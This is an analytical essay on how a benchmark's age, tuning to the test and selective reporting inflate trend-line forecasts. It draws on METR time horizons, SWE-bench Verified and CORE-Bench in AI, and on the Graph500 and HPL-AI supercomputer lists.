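# How benchmark age, tuning and selective submission distort trend lines in AI forecasting

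## How can a benchmark's age bend a trend line?

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule for comparing computer systems. One supercomputer benchmark measures how fast a machine can search a very large graph. SWE-bench Verified, an AI benchmark, counts how many of 500 real software problems a language model can fix. The test stays the same while the systems change, so forecasters of AI progress often take the best scores from past years, draw a line through them and extend it.

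Scores on a new benchmark rise partly for reasons that have little to do with better systems. People learn how to run the test well, tune their systems to it, and choose which results to publish. Those gains shrink as the benchmark ages, but a trend line fitted to the early years assumes they will continue at the same rate. The resulting error can be very large. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* reports that the top score on Graph500, a list of supercomputers, rose more than a thousandfold in two years and then went flat.

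### From scores to a date

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a machine-learning benchmark: something to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The leaderboard matters most for forecasting because it supplies the record series, which is the best score published up to each date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) keeps only the models that beat every earlier release, and describes this as the usual practice at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does much the same for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, then fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to each record series. A record series never falls, because it leaves out any result below the current record, and a lucky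 high score stays in it until a later one beats it.

The trend line is the curve the forecaster fits to those scores and extends into the future. It is often a straight line through the logarithms of the scores, since anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on that scale. The slope gives a growth rate, and the point where the line crosses some threshold gives the predicted date for reaching it.

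METR's best-known forecast, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), shows the steps. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They ran 13 AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time a person needed. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, that was 59 minutes. A regression of the logarithm of the time horizon on release date gave a doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days). A working month of 167 hours is about 7.4 doublings above 59 minutes, which would take 4.3 years at that rate. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

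That date depends heavily on the slope. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons on 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days, and at that rate the same 7.4 doublings take 1.8 years. An error in the level changes the date less. If every time horizon were ten times too long, the crossing would come 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at the original rate. No one can yet check the month-long threshold directly, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

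### A model with four parts

A simple model shows where benchmark age enters:

log score = capability at that date + tuning gain at that benchmark age + selection effect + noise

With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling. Capability is the underlying ability that the forecaster cares about. The selection effect is the shift that comes from publishing only some of the systems or runs that people tested, or could have tested. Noise is chance variation between runs. Tuning is work aimed at raising the score on this particular benchmark, and the gain from it depends on benchmark age, the time since the first published results:

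tuning gain = G(1 − exp(−age/τ))

G is the total that tuning will eventually add, in doublings. τ (tau) sets how quickly that gain builds up. Tuning has added 63% of G when the benchmark's age equals τ, and 95% when the age is three times τ. The term exp(−age/τ) starts at one and decays towards zero, so the tuning gain starts at zero and climbs towards G. The period of the climb is the benchmark's maturation. The exponential form is an assumption, and a convenient way to express that people tend to find the large improvements first. Other curves that rise steeply and then level off would have a similar effect on a forecast.

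A benchmark's age here means the time from its launch to the test run, which may be long after the system's release. METR tested models as old as GPT-2, from 2019, on tasks it wrote years later. Improvements in how people run the test should therefore distort METR's trend less than the trend on a leaderboard that adds results one by one over the years.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) has a similar model, in which a score reflects hidden quality plus a systematic bias and noise, and a benchmark that loses validity becomes a less precise signal. This imprecision scatters points around the trend line, and more data helps. The tuning gain is worse for a forecaster because it is smaller at the start than later, so more data from the same early years only adds confidence in the wrong slope. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing several trend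 lines, but this doesn't help much if all the benchmarks are young, since tuning steepens every line.

Many AI scores are percentages, which can't keep doubling, so a trend model needs a scale without a ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It expresses the score of AI model m on benchmark b as σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how quickly scores respond to the difference, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The equation keeps each benchmark's difficulty fixed over time. If people get better at running a benchmark, its effective difficulty falls, and the fit will tend to count some of that fall as higher capability in later models.

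The scale also limits what anyone can conclude from the shape of a curve. Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other. A series of records that climbs and then flattens is suspicious only if steady capability growth would be a straight line on the scale used.

### Six years of an invented benchmark

Suppose capability doubles every year, G is 4 doublings, τ is one year, and selection and noise are zero. At the end of year two, a forecaster draws a straight line from the first score through the latest one. All figures below are in doublings since launch.

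| Year | Capability | Tuning gain | Score | Forecaster's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |

After two years the score has risen about 5.5 doublings, or 2.7 a year, while capability has grown by one doubling a year. A trend line extended from those two years of scores reaches 16.4 doublings by year six, but the score reaches 10, so the line is too high by 6.4 doublings, or roughly 80-fold. The line reaches ten doublings after 3.7 years, while the score takes six.

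If the forecaster had waited and drawn the line from year two to year four, the line would have reached 10.4 doublings in year six, which is too high by a factor of about 1.3. The two cases use the same benchmark and systems and differ only in the age of the data.

The 80-fold figure comes from invented inputs and changes greatly with them. If G is half a doubling, the two-year line overshoots the year-six score by a factor of only 1.7. If G is 4 doublings but τ is ten years, tuning is still adding to the score in year six, and the line overshoots by a factor of about 1.3. So the overshoot is greatest when tuning is large relative to real progress and mostly finishes around the time the forecaster draws the line. The actual sizes of G and τ have to be measured.

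Real capability growth is also less steady than in the table. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year. Faster capability growth can hide the fading of the tuning gain or outweigh it.

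### Catch-up gains and test-only gains

The tuning term covers two kinds of gain. A catch-up gain reveals ability that a system already had but earlier runs did not show. A test-only gain raises the score without a matching improvement on similar work outside the test.

Catch-up and test-only gains both make the slope too steep, but they make different scores wrong. If all four doublings in the example are catch-up, the first score was 16 times too low and the year-six score is right. If all four are test-only, the first score was right and the year-six score is 16 times too high, because the score has risen by ten doublings and ability by only six. In that case, the line at 16.4 doublings overstates ability by a factor of about 1,300, compared with about 80 if the doublings are catch-up.

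CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, showed a large catch-up gain in December 2025. Its developers had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% using their own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it scored 78%. Corrections to the grading then raised the score to 95%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Because Claude Code is a general-purpose tool, catch-up is a likelier explanation than a trick specific to the test.

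Better scaffolds don't always help. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the older Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the team's scaffold and 42% with Claude Code. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's time horizons, notes that METR tried Claude Code and a similar tool, Codex, and found no difference. METR (2026) cautioned that its fixed token budget, which capped how much text each model could process, may have been too small for those tools.

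SWE-bench Verified is the best-known recent case of test-only gains. The top score had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting it. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The same investigation also found errors that could lower scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, at least 59.4% had material flaws, and many of these flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions.

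A series of record scores alone can't separate the two kinds of gain. A test-only bonus that grows towards G and a shortfall that shrinks from G to zero trace identical curves, because G(1 − exp(−age/τ)) equals G − G·exp(−age/τ). *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues similarly that researchers have no standard way to tell whether a single high score on SWE-bench Verified reflects transferable skill, accidental fitting to the test's format or leaked training data, or a mixture.

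In a same-system rerun, testers run an unchanged machine or model again with later software or methods, as Carlini did. Any rise in score beyond noise must then come from something other than a better system. A rerun can't show whether the gain carries over to other work. To find that out, testers need a fresh test, with new questions of the same kind that nobody had seen when the system was built. After Opus 4.5 passed 80%, the CORE-Bench team decided to open a second set of papers it had kept back for this purpose.

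### Forecasting the score or the ability

A forecaster predicting the top leaderboard score next December should count every kind of tuning, because all of it raises the score. One predicting what AI systems will be able to do should exclude test-only gains, and should include catch-up gains in the estimate of the current level but not in the long-run growth rate.

People easily confuse these two questions. Epoch AI recounts that some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise fast by the end of 2025 because laboratories optimize their models for that benchmark. The median forecast of 88% was above the actual score of 81%. Optimization is still a sensible reason to forecast a high score, but not a good reason to expect better software engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns policymakers that 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark doesn't imply that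 a model can build working applications.

A benchmark can overstate ability and still give the right growth rate. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or limited resources, and found that each extra point on a 16-point scale lowered the success rate by roughly 8 percentage points. Yet on tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. A steady gap like this between score and ability delays the date at which AI can do the real work but doesn't change the slope, whereas a widening gap makes the slope too steep.

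There are reasons to expect the gap between test scores and real ability to widen somewhat. Grace argued in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when the measurements guide the work. A METR note (2026) on the limits of time horizons, by one of the original study's main authors, gives a more specific reason. Developers can train on anything that can be graded automatically, so it is hard to write gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at least a little. If that kind of training kept adding test-only gains at a constant rate, the trend in record scores would never flatten. Forecasts of scores would stay accurate while forecasts of ability became less accurate every year, and the leaderboard would not show the growing error.

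## Why did supercomputer graph-search records rise more than a thousandfold in two years?

The top score on Graph500, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they search a very large graph, rose from 7 billion edges per second in November 2010 to 15,363 billion in November 2012. Better machines account for only part of that rise. By November 2012, a Japanese supercomputer from 2010 ran the test 65 times as fast as the first record-holder had. More than half of the rise, counted in doublings, was therefore scores catching up with what machines could already do when the list began.

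### Two ways to test a supercomputer

The older and better-known ranking is the TOP500, which uses the Linpack test. Each machine solves a huge set of linear equations, and its score is the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) it completes per second, or FLOPS. Peter Kogge's *Performance Analysis of a Large Memory Application on Multiple Architectures* (2013) gives the usual complaints that Linpack is too regular and too heavy on arithmetic, whereas much more of the work in large scientific programs is finding and fetching data.

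Graph500 began in 2010 as a test of that other work. A graph here is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). *World's Most Powerful Big Data Machines Charted on Graph 500* (Jackson, 2012) gives the example of a social network, where people are the vertices and their connections are the edges. The program builds a graph, picks a vertex at random and looks for every vertex it can reach from there. It uses breadth-first search, which visits all the direct neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it finds no new vertices. The score, in traversed edges per second (TEPS), is the number of edges in the part of the graph it covered divided by the search time, which excludes building the graph and checking the answer.

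Submitters choose the size of the graph, which the lists give as a power of two called the scale. A graph of scale 36 has 2^36 vertices, or about 69 billion, and takes up roughly 18 terabytes of memory. A supercomputer is made up of thousands of small computers called nodes. No node can hold a graph that large, so the program spreads it over many nodes, and following an edge often means sending a message from one node to another.

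This leaves a lot of room for better programs. In the organisers' sample code for such machines, each edge triggers two messages, and Kogge found that sending them takes far longer than processing them on arrival. A common remedy is to collect all the updates bound for one node and send them together. Custom code helped much less on the Cray XMT, whose processors can all access the whole memory directly. On one 128-node XMT, custom code reached 1.31 billion edges per second, compared with 1.18 billion for the sample code.

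### The growth rate, recomputed

Intrepid, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, led Graph500's November 2010 list with 7.09 billion edges per second. Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led the November 2012 list with 15,363 billion. The top speed had risen by a factor of 2,168, or about 47-fold a year.

| List | Fastest entry | Billion edges per second | Nodes used |
|---|---|---|---|
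| November 2010 | Intrepid | 7.1 | 8,192 |
| June 2011 | Lomonosov | 43.4 | 4,096 |
| November 2011 | BlueGene/Q prototype | 253 | 4,096 |
| June 2012 | Mira and Sequoia (tied) | over 3,500 | – |
| November 2012 | Sequoia | 15,363 | 65,536 |
| November 2013 | Sequoia | 15,363 | 65,536 |

The June 2012 figure comes from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *New Argonne Supercomputer Ties for First Place on the Graph 500 Benchmark*. The last row comes from Graph500's list a year after the peak, when the record was unchanged.

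Published accounts tend to overstate the rise. Kogge reports that the record rose about 3,600-fold, at 62-fold a year for 2.5 years, but that rate would produce a rise of about 30,000-fold. The figures nearly agree if the period was two years (62² is 3,844), so the 2.5 is probably a slip. The 3,600-fold total is still too high, because a rise of that size to 15,363 billion implies a first record of 4.3 billion, and Intrepid scored 7.1 billion. AI Impacts, working from a chart, put the rise at 3.5 orders of magnitude (about 3,200-fold), and Jackson's news report put it at four.

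Linpack records also rose quickly in those two years, but far more slowly than Graph500 records. The top score went from 2.57 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion FLOPS) for the Chinese machine Tianhe-1A (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2012) to 17.59 petaflops for Titan (TOP500, *November 2012*). That is a 6.8-fold rise, or 2.6-fold a year. Kogge puts the average over about 20 years at 1.9-fold a year. Real machines were therefore improving unusually fast while Graph500 was new, so 2.6 is a fairer number than 1.9 to compare with 47.

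### What machines from 2010 could already do

The first list was easy to beat. It had nine entries, compared with 124 two years later, and several of the nine used only a small part of their machines. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2010), Intrepid ran on 8,192 of its 40,960 nodes, and Franklin, in second place, ran on 500 of 9,544. Five of the nine entries used the organisers' sample code. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tougher rating system evaluates nine supercomputer capabilities* (2010) reports that some owners of machines with very high Linpack rankings ran the new test and decided not to submit the results.

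Machines already running in 2010 kept joining later lists. TSUBAME 2.0, at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, reached fourth place on Graph500's November 2011 list with 100 billion edges per second, 14 times the first record. A year later the same 1,366 nodes reached 462 billion. Some of that speed came from the machine's graphics chips, since a run without them reached 203 billion. Hopper, a Cray machine in California also from 2010, reached 254 billion.

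TSUBAME 2.0's score of 462 billion is 65 times the first record, and Sequoia's 15,363 billion is 33 times TSUBAME 2.0's score. So six of the record's 11 doublings came from getting more out of machines that existed when the list began, and five came from newer machines and the programs written for them. Six is a minimum, because Tianhe-1A, the fastest Linpack machine of November 2010, might have done better than TSUBAME 2.0 but does not appear among the top 100 entries two years later. In the previous section's model, G (the total that tuning eventually adds) was at least six doublings here, all within two years, compared with four for the invented benchmark.

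### More nodes, better hardware, better programs

Comparing the two record-holders, Intrepid and Sequoia, lets us divide the same 11 doublings by cause. The comparison is easier than most because both machines belong to IBM's BlueGene family, Intrepid to generation P and Sequoia to generation Q.

Sequoia's run used eight times as many nodes as Intrepid's. Extra nodes help only if the program can use them. Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, scored 0.86 billion edges per second on 512 nodes in November 2010. On Graph500's June 2011 list it scored 0.97 billion on 18,688 nodes, a gain of 12% from 36 times as many nodes. Programs for other machines scaled far better. Kogge found that the best speeds across all the lists rose with the number of nodes to the power 0.92, so eight times the nodes gave nearly seven times the speed.

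The remaining 271-fold came from each node doing more. A BlueGene/Q node has four times as many processor cores as a BlueGene/P node, each running almost twice as fast, and 8.6 times the bandwidth to other nodes, according to the specifications in Kogge's paper. (Kogge's text gives a 40-fold bandwidth gain, but that counts the faster links twice, because it multiplies the gain per link by the gain for the whole node.) If traffic between nodes was the bottleneck, better hardware accounts for about 8.6-fold of the gain per node, which leaves about 31-fold for better programs. That makes three doublings from more nodes, three from better hardware and five from better programs. The split between hardware and programs is rough, since BlueGene machines also have special circuits for synchronizing nodes, which the bandwidth figure doesn't include.

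Same-system reruns give more direct evidence, because the hardware drops out. The Graph500 lists have several with matching node counts:

| Machine | Earlier score (billion) | Later score (billion) | Graph size, later run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1,800 nodes | 25.0 (June 2011) | 112.7 (Nov. 2011) | same | 4.5-fold |
| Intrepid, 32,768 nodes | 18.5 (June 2011) | 78.4 (Nov. 2011) | one-eighth | 4.2-fold |
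| Franklin, 4,000 nodes | 19.9 (June 2011) | 19.3 (Nov. 2011) | same | none |
| TSUBAME 2.0, 1,366 nodes | 99.9 (Nov. 2011) | 462 (Nov. 2012) | half | 4.6-fold |
| BlueGene/Q, 512 nodes | 11.3 (June 2011) | 172 (Nov. 2012) | four times | 15-fold |

Kogge reports a 17-fold gain for BlueGene/Q by comparing the 512-node machine of 2011 with the best result per node from any later one, and concludes that only better algorithms can explain it because the hardware was identical. The 2011 machine was a prototype, so the hardware may not have been quite identical, but a few changes between prototype and product would hardly produce a gain that large. The gains are also very uneven across machines. Franklin's scores were nearly identical, which may mean that nobody tried again.

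Kogge reports a gain of more than 1,000-fold per node in the first year and a half, much of which came from a switch from one kind of machine to another. The figure compares the best score per node on each list, whatever the machine. On the first list, the leaders managed about 0.01 billion edges per second per node, on machines with hundreds of nodes. Later leaders were mostly single computers from a company called Convey, which had very fast internal memory and didn't need to communicate with other nodes. One of them scored 14.6 billion in November 2012. Kogge thinks better algorithms are the more likely explanation for most of the gain, but the 15- to 17-fold gain on BlueGene/Q is a far better guide to the effect of tuning.

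Some of the better programs also examined fewer edges. The score counts every edge in the part of the graph that the search covered, whether or not the program examined it, so skipping edges raises the score. Late in a search, when most vertices have already been reached, the program can check each remaining vertex's neighbours only until it finds one that the search has reached. Several entries on Graph500's June 2025 list carry the label "diropt", short for direction-optimising, the usual name for this technique. The technique is a real improvement for anyone who needs to search graphs of this kind, but it is closer to a test-only gain for anyone using the score to measure how fast a machine moves data.

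### Ranking by size, then by speed

The first two Graph500 lists ranked machines by the size of the graph they searched. As a result, in June 2011 a single-node machine at Livermore that searched 0.05 billion edges per second came seventh, one place above a machine that was 176 times as fast but had searched a smaller graph. Graph500 then announced that it would rank machines by speed from November 2011.

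A forecaster who takes the No. 1 entry from each of the first three lists gets 7.1, 18.5 and 253 billion. Only the June 2011 figure, 18.5 billion, is wrong as a speed record. Intrepid ranked first on that list because it had the largest graph, but Lomonosov, in third place, was more than twice as fast, at 43.4 billion. Using Intrepid's figure makes the jump in late 2011 look 14-fold when it was 6-fold. It doesn't affect the total increase over two years, because Intrepid in 2010 and Sequoia in 2012 were the fastest machines on their lists.

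The new rule, which ranked machines by speed first, probably also changed what operators aimed for. Until then, speed had only decided the order among machines that searched graphs of the same size. After the change, Intrepid's operators switched to a graph one-eighth the size, and a BlueGene/Q prototype took first place with a graph 1/64 the size of the previous winner's. Some of Intrepid's fourfold gain may therefore come from the smaller graph. Hopper gained 4.5-fold with no change in graph size, but its operators now had more reason to care about speed, so some of that gain may reflect work they could have done a year earlier. Smaller graphs can't explain the overall rise, because Sequoia set its record on a graph 16 times as large as the one in Intrepid's first run.

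### How AI Impacts handled the slope

AI Impacts used Graph500 to estimate what hardware with the capacity of a human brain would cost, as an input to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Most such estimates count calculations. An estimate based on TEPS would be fairly independent of those, and AI Impacts argued that it would also be more accurate, because the amount of information moving through the brain is easier to measure than the amount of computing the brain does. AI Impacts also expected communication to be a bottleneck in anything as large as a brain, as it is in a supercomputer.

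The current price was easier to estimate. Sequoia cost about $250 million. Over an assumed five-year life, that plus cheap electricity comes to about $6,100 an hour. By then the machine scored 23,751 billion edges per second, so one billion edges per second cost about $0.26 an hour. An iPad near the bottom of the list had the same hourly cost per billion edges per second.

A forecast also needed a growth rate, but AI Impacts did not use the Graph500 record's implausible rate of 47-fold a year, or tenfold every seven months. Graph500's slides for its ninth list, presented at a 2014 conference, attributed the steep climb and sudden halt to "maturation of the benchmark", and AI Impacts found two signs that this explanation was right. Some of the early growth came from existing supercomputers being tested for the first time. That couldn't be the only cause, because Sequoia and Mira had both been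 tested by June 2012 and still scored much higher later. AI Impacts suggested that people had been writing better software for the problem or otherwise learning how to run it on particular machines, as the reruns show.

AI Impacts instead assumed that traversed edges per second (TEPS) per dollar would grow as fast as FLOPS per dollar, which had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century. It had compared the top eight machines on Graph500, all of which also had FLOPS scores from the Linpack benchmark. After adjusting for machines that used only some of their cores on the graph test (Tianhe-2 used 6%), it found that each delivered roughly one to two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS.

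The weak point in AI Impacts' reasoning is that a ratio of Graph500 to Linpack scores that holds across eight machines at one date may not hold over time. In November 2010, the top Graph500 score was about 3 million edges per second for every trillion FLOPS of the top Linpack score. Two years later, it was 900 million. AI Impacts assumed the ratio had stopped changing, which is reasonable if tuning caused most of the change and the easy tuning was over.

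### The record after 2012

Tuning continued on some machines after the record went flat. Sequoia's later score of 23,751 billion was 55% above its 2012 score, but that run appears to have used all the machine's cores, 50% more than before, so the score per core barely rose. Over the same period, Japan's K computer went from 5,524 billion to 19,585 billion with at most 34% more cores. BlueGene/Q was close to its limit, while people were still learning how to run the test on K. K's gains don't show up in the record series because it started so far behind.

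Fugaku, K's successor, shows the same pattern at the top of the list. Its certificates from Graph500 (2020) give 70,980 billion edges per second for June 2020 and 102,956 billion for that November. The certificates omit node counts, so some of that increase may come from using more of the machine. The score then stayed flat for two years, with 102,955 billion on Graph500's November 2022 certificate. It rose to 137,096 billion in June 2023 and to 204,068 billion in June 2025, when Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025) reported an eleventh straight win.

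Fugaku's score doubled in a little over two and a half years with no new supercomputer. Graph500's late 2023 and June 2025 lists both show runs on 152,064 nodes, and the score rose 47% between them, so most of the later improvement can't have come from extra hardware. NTT's joint press release *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」を用いて Graph500 の世界第 1 位を獲得* (2023) reports that the company had joined the team, bringing experience in fast graph analysis, to work on software that would get more out of the machine. The graph also grew fourfold between 2022 and 2025, so the runs were not identical.

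A doubling in that time is about 1.3-fold a year. BlueGene/Q had gained about 15-fold in less than a year and a half, so gains from tuning had slowed a great deal. But real progress in the record had slowed too. From late 2020 to mid-2025, every rise in the Graph500 record came from Fugaku beating its own earlier score, so a trend line through those years would measure software work on one machine.

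Then Nvidia took first place in November 2025, and RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirmed that Fugaku had dropped to second. On Nvidia's blog, Prachi Goel reports 410 trillion edges per second on 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 graphics processors (GPUs). On the June 2025 list, a cluster in the same city with the same type of GPU had scored 126.8 trillion on 512 nodes. With eight GPUs per node, the usual number, that is 4,096 GPUs, so twice the GPUs gave 3.2 times the speed. An older Nvidia entry on the June list, also with H100s, ran different software and reached less than a quarter of the November speed per GPU. These clusters may differ in their networks, but it looks as though a new kind of hardware restarts part of the learning 15 years after the benchmark's launch, an effect that counting benchmark age from the first list misses.

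The 410 trillion record was still the latest in June 2026, when Graph500's *Executive Committee* page showed no newer list. If a forecaster in November 2012 had extended the record of 15,363 billion to November 2025 at the early slope of 47-fold a year, the forecast would have been too high by a factor of about 10^20. At the TOP500's historical 1.9-fold a year, it would have been about 160 times too high.

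Using the older slope removes almost all of the error, but the forecast is still off by a factor of 160. The remaining error reflects a general slowdown in supercomputer growth and has little to do with benchmark age. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists a new Chinese machine at 2,198 petaflops in June 2026, and TOP500 (2026) found the top ten unchanged in November. The Linpack record therefore grew about 1.4-fold a year from November 2012, well below its earlier 1.9, and the Graph500 record grew about 1.3-fold. AI Impacts assumed tenfold growth every four years, or 1.8-fold a year, but in speed per dollar. Record speeds can't be used to test that assumption directly, because they also depend on how much people spend on the largest machines.

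## Do other supercomputer tests show the same early climb?

At least one other test, HPL-AI, shows the same early climb, though on a smaller scale than Graph500. One unchanged machine more than tripled its score on HPL-AI, which dates from 2019, in under two and a half years, while its score on the much older Linpack test stayed the same. The scores that make HPCG, a test limited mainly by memory speed, look like an exception don't cover its first six years.

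### Linpack with shorter numbers

HPL-AI, now called HPL-MxP, sets the same equation-solving problem as Linpack. Linpack requires 64-bit numbers throughout, but AI models can run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so chip makers have added circuits that process these shorter numbers much faster. In HPL-AI, the machine uses short numbers to find a rough solution, then corrects it in several rounds. A run is valid only if the final answer meets Linpack's accuracy limit within 50 rounds of correction (Dongarra and Luszczek, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, 2025).

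The score also uses Linpack's formula, which counts about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations, whether the machine worked in 64 bits or 16, and divides by the total time. The ratio of a machine's two scores is therefore roughly how many times faster it reaches an equally accurate answer by using lower-precision numbers.

The first run was in June 2019 on Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Buck reports in *World’s Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record* that Summit solved just over 10 million equations in 26 minutes, while a Linpack run would have taken 77 minutes. Summit scored 445 petaflops, compared with 148.6 on Linpack.

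| Date | HPL-AI score (petaflops) | Linpack score (petaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 445 | 148.6 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 550 | 148.6 | 3.7 |
| June 2021 | 1,150 | 148.6 | 7.7 |
| November 2021 | 1,411 | 148.6 | 9.5 |

The middle two HPL-AI scores come from OLCF (2021), the computing centre that ran Summit. The last comes from *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks*, by Lu, Matheson and colleagues. The score rose 3.2-fold in total, or about 1.7 doublings, with no new hardware.

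Summit had more room for improvement on HPL-AI than on Linpack. Its Linpack score was about three-quarters of its rated 64-bit speed of 200 petaflops. Its GPUs are 16 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and the specifications in Lu and colleagues' paper add up to about 3,460 petaflops for the whole machine. The first HPL-AI run reached 13% of that, and the last reached 41%. Forty years of experience with Linpack had left little to gain on that test, but much of that experience didn't carry over to HPL-AI. A network that kept up with 64-bit arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when the arithmetic is several times faster.

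### What the engineers changed

The largest jump, from 550 to 1,150 petaflops, followed work by a team at Nvidia, which makes Summit's GPUs. The team included Azzam Haidar, one of the test's designers. According to OLCF, performance rose because the nodes began to send each other data in mixed precision too, and because Nvidia improved its library of mathematical routines.

Lu and colleagues, who worked at Oak Ridge, wrote another version. They started from Fugaku's program and adapted it to GPUs. Their score of 1,411 petaflops matches the 23% rise between June and November 2021 in BINUS's *Supercomputers Flex Their AI Muscles*, a university's repost of a news article. They also measured what individual choices were worth, mostly on 2,916 of Summit's roughly 27,600 GPUs:

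- Each Summit node has two network cards. Assigning traffic to specific ports, so that the program had more bandwidth, raised the speed by 36% to 60%.
- Arranging each node's six GPUs as a three-by-two block of the problem, instead of a single column, reduced the traffic between nodes and added 14%.
- The first full run in a session was 20% slower than the ones after it, so the team wrote a small program to warm the machine up.

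The best combination of settings was seven times as fast as the worst, largely because one way of sending data worked very badly with Summit's software. These figures compare options within one program, so they can't be added up to explain the 23%, but they show how much two competent first attempts on the same machine could differ.

Most of this is catch-up gain, because port assignment and a better library would also help other programs that move a lot of data or multiply large matrices. The warm-up is closer to a test-only gain, since a scientist running a single job would also have to spend time on the warm-up.

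Some early gains also came from starting with sample code that hadn't been adapted to particular hardware. Dongarra and Luszczek supply this code to show what a program might look like. They don't expect it to perform near the optimum, and they say a publishable result needs further work.

### Frontier and Aurora

Frontier, Summit's successor at Oak Ridge, first appeared on the lists in May 2022. By November its HPL-MxP score had risen by one exaflop (1,000 petaflops), or about 15%, to 7.9 exaflops, while its Linpack score stayed at 1.1 exaflops. "Frontier hasn't really changed," said Bronson Messer, the centre's director of science, in OLCF's *charting the new frontier* (2022). "We're just getting better at measuring how fast it can really go."

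Even specialists underestimated Frontier's performance. After reaching 2.4 exaflops on about 40% of the machine, Lu and colleagues wrote that they had reason to expect 5 exaflops from all of it. Frontier's score was already about 6.9 exaflops in May 2022, and it had risen to 11.4 by November 2024.

Extra nodes account for part of the later gains. Frontier had 9,408 nodes in 2022, according to HPCwire (2022), and more than 9,800 two years later. OLCF (2024) reports that Frontier's Linpack score had just risen by roughly 150 petaflops, to 1.35 exaflops. Al Geist, Frontier's project director, attributed about half of that gain to the new nodes. The article also credits the team's experience and better math libraries from the companies that built the machine and its chips. If Geist is right, work other than adding nodes raised the score by about 6%.

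On HPL-MxP, Frontier's score rose from 10.2 to 11.4 exaflops, a 12% gain that OLCF doesn't break down. If the earlier run used all the original nodes, the extra nodes added about 4% and everything else about 7%. HPL-MxP was five years old by then, and Frontier seems to have gained about as much from better software on it as on Linpack, which dates from 1979. This comparison relies on one official's rough estimate and an assumption about node counts, but similar gains are what one would expect if most of the easy tuning was already done.

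The figures for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, are more precise. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, give node counts for each run:

| Test | Earlier run | Later run | Total gain | Gain per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 0.585 exaflops, 5,439 nodes (Nov. 2023) | 1.012 exaflops, 9,234 nodes (May 2024) | 73% | 1.9% |
| HPL-MxP | 10.6 exaflops, 9,234 nodes (May 2024) | 11.64 exaflops, 9,500 nodes (Nov. 2024) | 9.8% | 6.7% |

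Almost all of the Linpack gain came from using more of the machine. For HPL-MxP, the clearest change was that the later run used the low-precision arithmetic circuits in Aurora's CPUs. Goto and colleagues treat 6.7% as the upper limit on this change's contribution, because the state of the machine also differed between runs and they had no time for controlled comparisons at full scale.

The Aurora team stopped submitting results after November 2024, when the machine switched to scientific work, so its flat score since then is not evidence that it had reached its limit.

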